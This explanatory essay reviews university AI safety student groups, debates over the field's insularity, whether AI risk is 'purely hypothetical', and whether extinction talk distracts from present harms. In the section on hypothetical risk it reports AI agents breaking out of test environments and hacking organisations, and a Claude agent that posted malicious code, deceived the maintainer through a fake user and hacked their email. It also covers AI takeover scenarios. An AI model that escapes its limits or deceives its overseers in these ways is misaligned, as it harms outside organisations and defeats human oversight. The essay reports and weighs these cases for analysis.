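By February 2026 the course was established at Stanford. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026), a brochure for corporate partners, lists CS120 as a foundational course, SERI as an affiliated organization and Open Philanthropy as a sponsor. It offers companies recruitment access from $150,000 a year and, to attract sponsors, describes the center's courses as "a pipeline" of researchers, many of them available for industry to recruit. Mukobi used the same word in the Post's report, where it seemed faintly sinister.

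Lamparth has since become a research fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy centre at Stanford. Obeid, a colleague there, asked Lamparth which risks were most worrying over the next two to five years. Lamparth named premature deployment and the concentration of power in a few companies, not extinction.

### What members went on to do

Mukobi became a research fellow at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, and by 2024 was about to start a doctorate at Berkeley. With Lamparth and others, he wrote a paper on language models that play national leaders in simulated conflicts. Lamparth told CISAC that the models tended to start arms races and that some used nuclear weapons first. Edwards had hoped students would worry about a similar military danger. But Mukobi started SAIA, so his career isn't evidence that its recruiting worked.

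Groups elsewhere have published more figures, nearly all reported by their own organizers. In autumn 2022 the Harvard and MIT groups received more than 230 applications for a joint introductory course and enrolled about 130 people. About 60 were still attending near the end, according to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*. The organizers had mainly advertised alignment as an interesting technical problem, and thought this worked well. They noticed that many participants' favourite technical material came in weeks seven and eight, by which time many others had dropped out.

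Harvard's group had 15 or more active members three months after its launch, according to *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*, and 35 by March 2023, according to The Harvard Crimson. Its members released more than 24 papers and policy works in the summer of 2024, according to *AISST's 2024 Summer in Research* (AI Safety Student Team, 2024). The university seems comfortable with the group, which appears in the *Open House Handout* (2025) from the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's internet research centre.

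MIT AI Alignment now reports more than 300 active members and 43 papers by members and alumni. It accepts people from outside MIT, so the papers aren't all student work, and some of the authors would presumably have published without the group.

Georgia Tech's organizers are the most candid about what failed. In 2025–26 they accepted about 170 of 359 applicants to their introductory courses. Roughly half of the technical students and 85% of the policy students finished. More than 15 members won paid fellowships or jobs in what the organizers called an outlier year. The organizers named Anthropic, RAND and the UK AI Security Institute among alumni destinations. But only two of about 40 people who joined the group's self-study cohorts still work with it, and the organizers expect only two of the six research projects they mentored to produce something publishable.

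These results count somewhat against Mukobi's assumption about exposure. The year before, Yixiong and Parv had estimated that fewer than 20% of those who took the introductory course became engaged members. By 2026 Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative was advising other groups to invest in a few highly motivated people instead of recruiting widely. Almost all its members who had completed competitive fellowships, or seemed likely to stay in the field, had shown an interest early on. They may have been heading for AI safety already, or the first few meetings may have persuaded them. At least one commenter's experience fits Mukobi's hopes, since they said the group played a substantial part in introducing them to AI safety and they went on to work on it full-time.

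### The groups in 2026

It is hard to tell how active Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA) is now. Its EA Forum listing still has a mission statement about getting students into AI safety careers but shows no upcoming events. This is weak evidence of inactivity, since a campus club has better places to advertise. Stanford EA is recruiting a new board after previous leaders left for career opportunities, and its web page still contains template entries such as "Mentor Name".

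SERI is clearly active. In-person registration for its April 2026 symposium was full, and the programme opened with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and closed with Luby (Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, 2026). Only two of the eight main sessions had AI in the title, and the others included sessions on biodefence, nuclear threats and energy.

AI safety groups now exist on many more campuses than the 20 or so in Tiku's article. In autumn 2025, Kairos supported 65 organizers at 51 universities in 11 countries. The total is probably higher, because this count leaves out groups that Kairos doesn't support.

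Some organizers still want many more AI safety groups at universities. *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring*, a 2026 appeal for people to start them, cites a 2023 survey in which university groups were the most common career influence on people working on catastrophic risks. Like Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, it has the weakness of covering only people who had entered the field.

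## Whether the ideas were untested, insular or a distraction

### Forum comments and peer review

Students in these groups read forum posts about AI risk as well as research papers. Edwards had likened the forums to peer review. He found them readable but thought they lacked the precision that comes from presenting ideas to experts. In the Anchorage Daily News reprint, he calls the result an "alternate universe" that cuts out academia.

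At a journal or conference, an editor picks the reviewers, who are usually specialists and often anonymous. They read the work before publication and can block it. On a forum, the author publishes first and anyone can comment. The comments come quickly and in public, and may be more thorough than a tired reviewer's report, but the author can ignore them. The bigger weakness is that the commenters select themselves. People who already fear AI will spot a bad step in an argument more easily than a bad assumption they all share. They may also not know that another field has already tried the idea.

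Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in late 2025, gives examples of both problems. Researchers in natural language processing complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model computes its answers, kept "rediscovering" existing methods. Another team compared work on "scheming" by AI systems to the ape-language research of 50 years ago, in which confirmation bias and insularity misled well-meaning researchers. Transformer published these criticisms even though it had a reason to go easy on the field, since its main funder, as the article discloses, is Coefficient Giving.

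The article also describes how the forums do their own vetting. Many alignment researchers post on LessWrong, a rationalist site, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To become a member of the Alignment Forum, a writer must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and a job in AI alignment isn't enough. This keeps out a lot of bad work, but it also means that insiders judge which work is good.

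Researchers have sensible reasons to avoid slow journals. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may not want to spend time writing. Peer review in computer science also works poorly, and some overworked reviewers use ChatGPT to do their reviews.

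Those reasons apply to most of machine learning, where researchers of all kinds post papers online before review. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, heard less flattering reasons from safety researchers outside universities. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, which is almost exactly what Edwards was complaining about. They also said that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy and didn't want to.

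Ahmed, whom Tiku quoted, had been studying the movement's social structures since spring 2022. Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture*, explained the method. She and her Princeton colleagues read the founding texts on existential risk, identified which research, fellowships and institutions donors were funding, and described what the money produced. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, names Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang as her collaborators on this and a related project. They found four practices that sustain the community:

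- **Forums and career advice.** Someone who has read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* can find like-minded people on the EA Forum, and the nonprofit 80,000 Hours can point them to jobs.
- **Forecasting.** Professional forecasters predict, for example, when a model will reach a certain test score. If a model gets there early, some people in the field treat this as a reason to spend more on safety.
- **Research.** Topics include unexpected abilities in larger models, alignment and rare disasters, but also privacy, cybersecurity and algorithmic bias.
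- **Prizes.** Competitions offer up to $1 million, split among the winners, and organisers increasingly attach them to academic computer science conferences.

Ahmed's most useful observation is that newcomers with no interest in EA still have to pass through institutions that EA shaped. She asked whether the field might become an "epistemic monoculture" that crowds out other views. The study can't show whether this is happening, because the team started from what donors had funded and so was bound to find a network tied together by donors. The study also described one community without comparing it to other young fields, many of which have their own forums, prizes and career advice. Ahmed also placed the feared danger "hundreds of years from now", which is hard to reconcile with Hilton's account of colleagues who expected human-level AI within two years.

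The claim that academia was left out looks weaker now than in 2023. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers in the proceedings of twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, excluding preprints and forum posts, and classified 2,874 as purely about safety. But the search keywords probably also matched papers by many authors with no connection to EA or the forums. So technical safety research has had plenty of outside review, much more than the argument that made the students worry, that advanced AI might kill everyone.

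### "A purely hypothetical risk"

Tiku called that danger "purely hypothetical". The phrase was accurate in that the danger had never occurred, but it also suggests that the danger deserves less attention than a proven one.

The philosopher Huw Price objected to that suggestion in *Big bang, low bar* (Royal Society Open Science, 2024). He cited Tiku's article as an example of a dismissive attitude, though he aimed most of his criticism at an editorial in Nature. He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and Price took this as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that could wipe out humanity. Anyone dismissing the danger would therefore need to be extremely confident that it isn't real.

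The obvious objection is that this principle would let anyone block anything by imagining a big enough catastrophe. Price replied that the probabilities people give for AI disaster are far from tiny. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5%, if AI reaches human-level intelligence. That answers the objection only if such estimates are informative, and they are opinions about a kind of event that has never happened. Price is right that being hypothetical is not a reason to ignore a risk, but his principle doesn't determine how much money or student effort the risk deserves.

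Speaking for Open Philanthropy, Levine made a related comparison with pandemics, which he said people had also regarded as theoretical until the coronavirus. The comparison makes the case for AI risk look stronger than it is, because pandemics had killed millions of people long before 2020.

Edwards went further than Tiku, predicting that AI taking over the computers it would need to end humanity was "not happening", because there were too many humans in the loop and would be for 20 or 30 years. No such takeover has occurred, but only three of those years have passed, and his reason for confidence has become much weaker.

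In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during testing. Both companies disclosed the incidents themselves. The European Commission is reportedly preparing formal investigations, though officially it is still assessing the companies' replies to its questions.

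Another case bears more directly on Edwards's argument, because a human was in the loop. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, described it in November 2026 at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. During an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), the agent then hid this from the code's maintainer, created a fake user to argue that the request was reasonable, and hacked the maintainer's email. Giving a person the power to refuse is a weak safeguard if the system can deceive them.

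At the same event, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and running things as humans do now, when people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He put the risk of a takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

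The break-ins are a different kind of evidence from these warnings because they happened. They show that capable agents sometimes ignore limits, attack outsiders and deceive people while pursuing a task, which are the early steps of the students' scenario. Nobody has observed the later steps, which would require a system to keep acting against people's wishes after they noticed, gather enough resources that nobody could shut it down, and then cause deaths on an enormous scale, deliberately or as a side effect. The GitHub agent was trying to finish a challenge that people had set, which falls far short of those later steps.

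Christiano's 10% estimate is one person's judgement about those later steps. He knows the technology well, but he is hardly independent of the community that critics call insular. He founded the Alignment Research Center and had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transformer reported that he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Hinton came to the subject from mainstream academic research, so his agreement is better evidence that the worry has spread beyond EA.

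"Purely hypothetical" would therefore be a poor description of rogue AI today. It still describes human extinction caused by AI, although there are much stronger reasons to take that possibility seriously than when Tiku wrote the article.

### Whether the fear of extinction crowded out present harms

Gebru told Tiku that "the conversation is just hijacked". The AI ethicists' argument is that the public, lawmakers and funders have limited attention, and that AI safety took a growing share of it, leaving less help for people harmed by existing systems, such as racist mortgage algorithms.

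Showing that AI safety took attention from present harms is harder than showing that attention is limited and that AI safety gained some. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions this step in one version of the argument, which blames talk of extinction for hype and investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then made more people worry about extinction. Even if talk of extinction did increase investment, that would not show that it led anyone to neglect current harms. The paper acknowledges, however, that technology executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from those harms.

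The critics also disagreed about whom fear of AI helped. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose aims were very different from Gebru's, complained that hype about AI dangers would hold the technology back.

Levine agreed that algorithmic racism deserves a robust response. He thought it shared a root with the larger danger, which is that AI systems don't behave as their programmers intend. Gertler expanded on this on the EA Forum. He argued that people don't regard worry about catastrophic sea-level rise as a distraction from today's extreme weather, and that some of the same guardrails could protect against both small and large AI harms.

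The shared cause is real for some harms. If a bank wants a fair lending model and gets a racist one, better alignment might fix the problem. But a company that trains a model on artists' work without paying them is doing what it meant to do, and an aligned model would not help the artists. The same is true of much surveillance. A shared cause also doesn't settle how a funder should divide a budget. Levine's stronger point is that Open Philanthropy chose the speculative risks partly because they were getting little attention from others. If its money had not gone to AI safety, it would probably have gone to other EA causes, so AI ethics may have lost little funding. It is more plausible that AI ethics lost the attention of regulators or talented students.

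Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction makes ordinary people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. One group read five headlines and short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

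The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The p-values are adjusted for the many hypotheses tested, and a result with a value below 0.05 is usually considered unlikely to be due to chance.

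| What people rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their impact if they occur | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact if they occur | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
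| Their likelihood within ten years | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood within ten years | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Only one of the seven results suggests distraction. It narrowly misses the threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. The only clear effect was the opposite of distraction, since people who had read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm. Participants in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

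This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make people forget about bias or job losses, at least straight after reading them. It is weak evidence about Gebru's complaint, because a participant can rate both kinds of harm highly, while a legislator with one afternoon for AI, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi also measured rankings of the risks and support for a petition, which come closer to a choice, but their published test of distraction uses the ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was more careful than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, interprets the experiments in much the same way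 and treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulation as open questions.

There is some evidence that AI safety affected policy. Ahmed pointed out that the British government built its AI Safety Summit in November 2023 around future catastrophe, not errors that had already caused people to lose their state benefits. She also noted that a White House executive order on AI from that autumn invoked a wartime production law to govern large models, but offered mostly "standards" and "guidelines" of uncertain force for known harms. These examples show that AI safety had influence, but not that either government would have done more about discrimination without it.

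AI safety doesn't appear to have crowded out AI ethics in academic publishing. Roytburg and Miller found 2,959 papers purely on ethics, slightly more than on safety, and another 609 that mixed the two. The combined yearly total for both fields grew from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, though ethics might have grown faster without competition from safety research.

The same analysis found that the two fields rarely work together. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. The separation ran both ways, so insularity is not unique to AI safety. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields, but the share was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected within five steps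 of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% under random labels. That gap is moderate, and half of the authors with two or more papers had published something that touched on both subjects.

Stanford now also has a group focused on AI ethics, Stanford Critical AI, which launched in March 2026 with a grant from the university's McCoy Family Center for Ethics. Its members come from computer science, law, sociology and the humanities, and they meet to read, argue and write about how AI affects power, ethics and governance. Several co-founders study bias, surveillance or languages that AI serves badly, subjects close to the ones Gebru said people were neglecting. The group has eight faculty advisers, including the computer scientist Terry Winograd and the political theorist Rob Reich, whereas SAIA had planned to put off approaching sceptical professors. One new group is not enough to show that attention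 has shifted back to present harms, but it gives students who want to work on them a group of their own.
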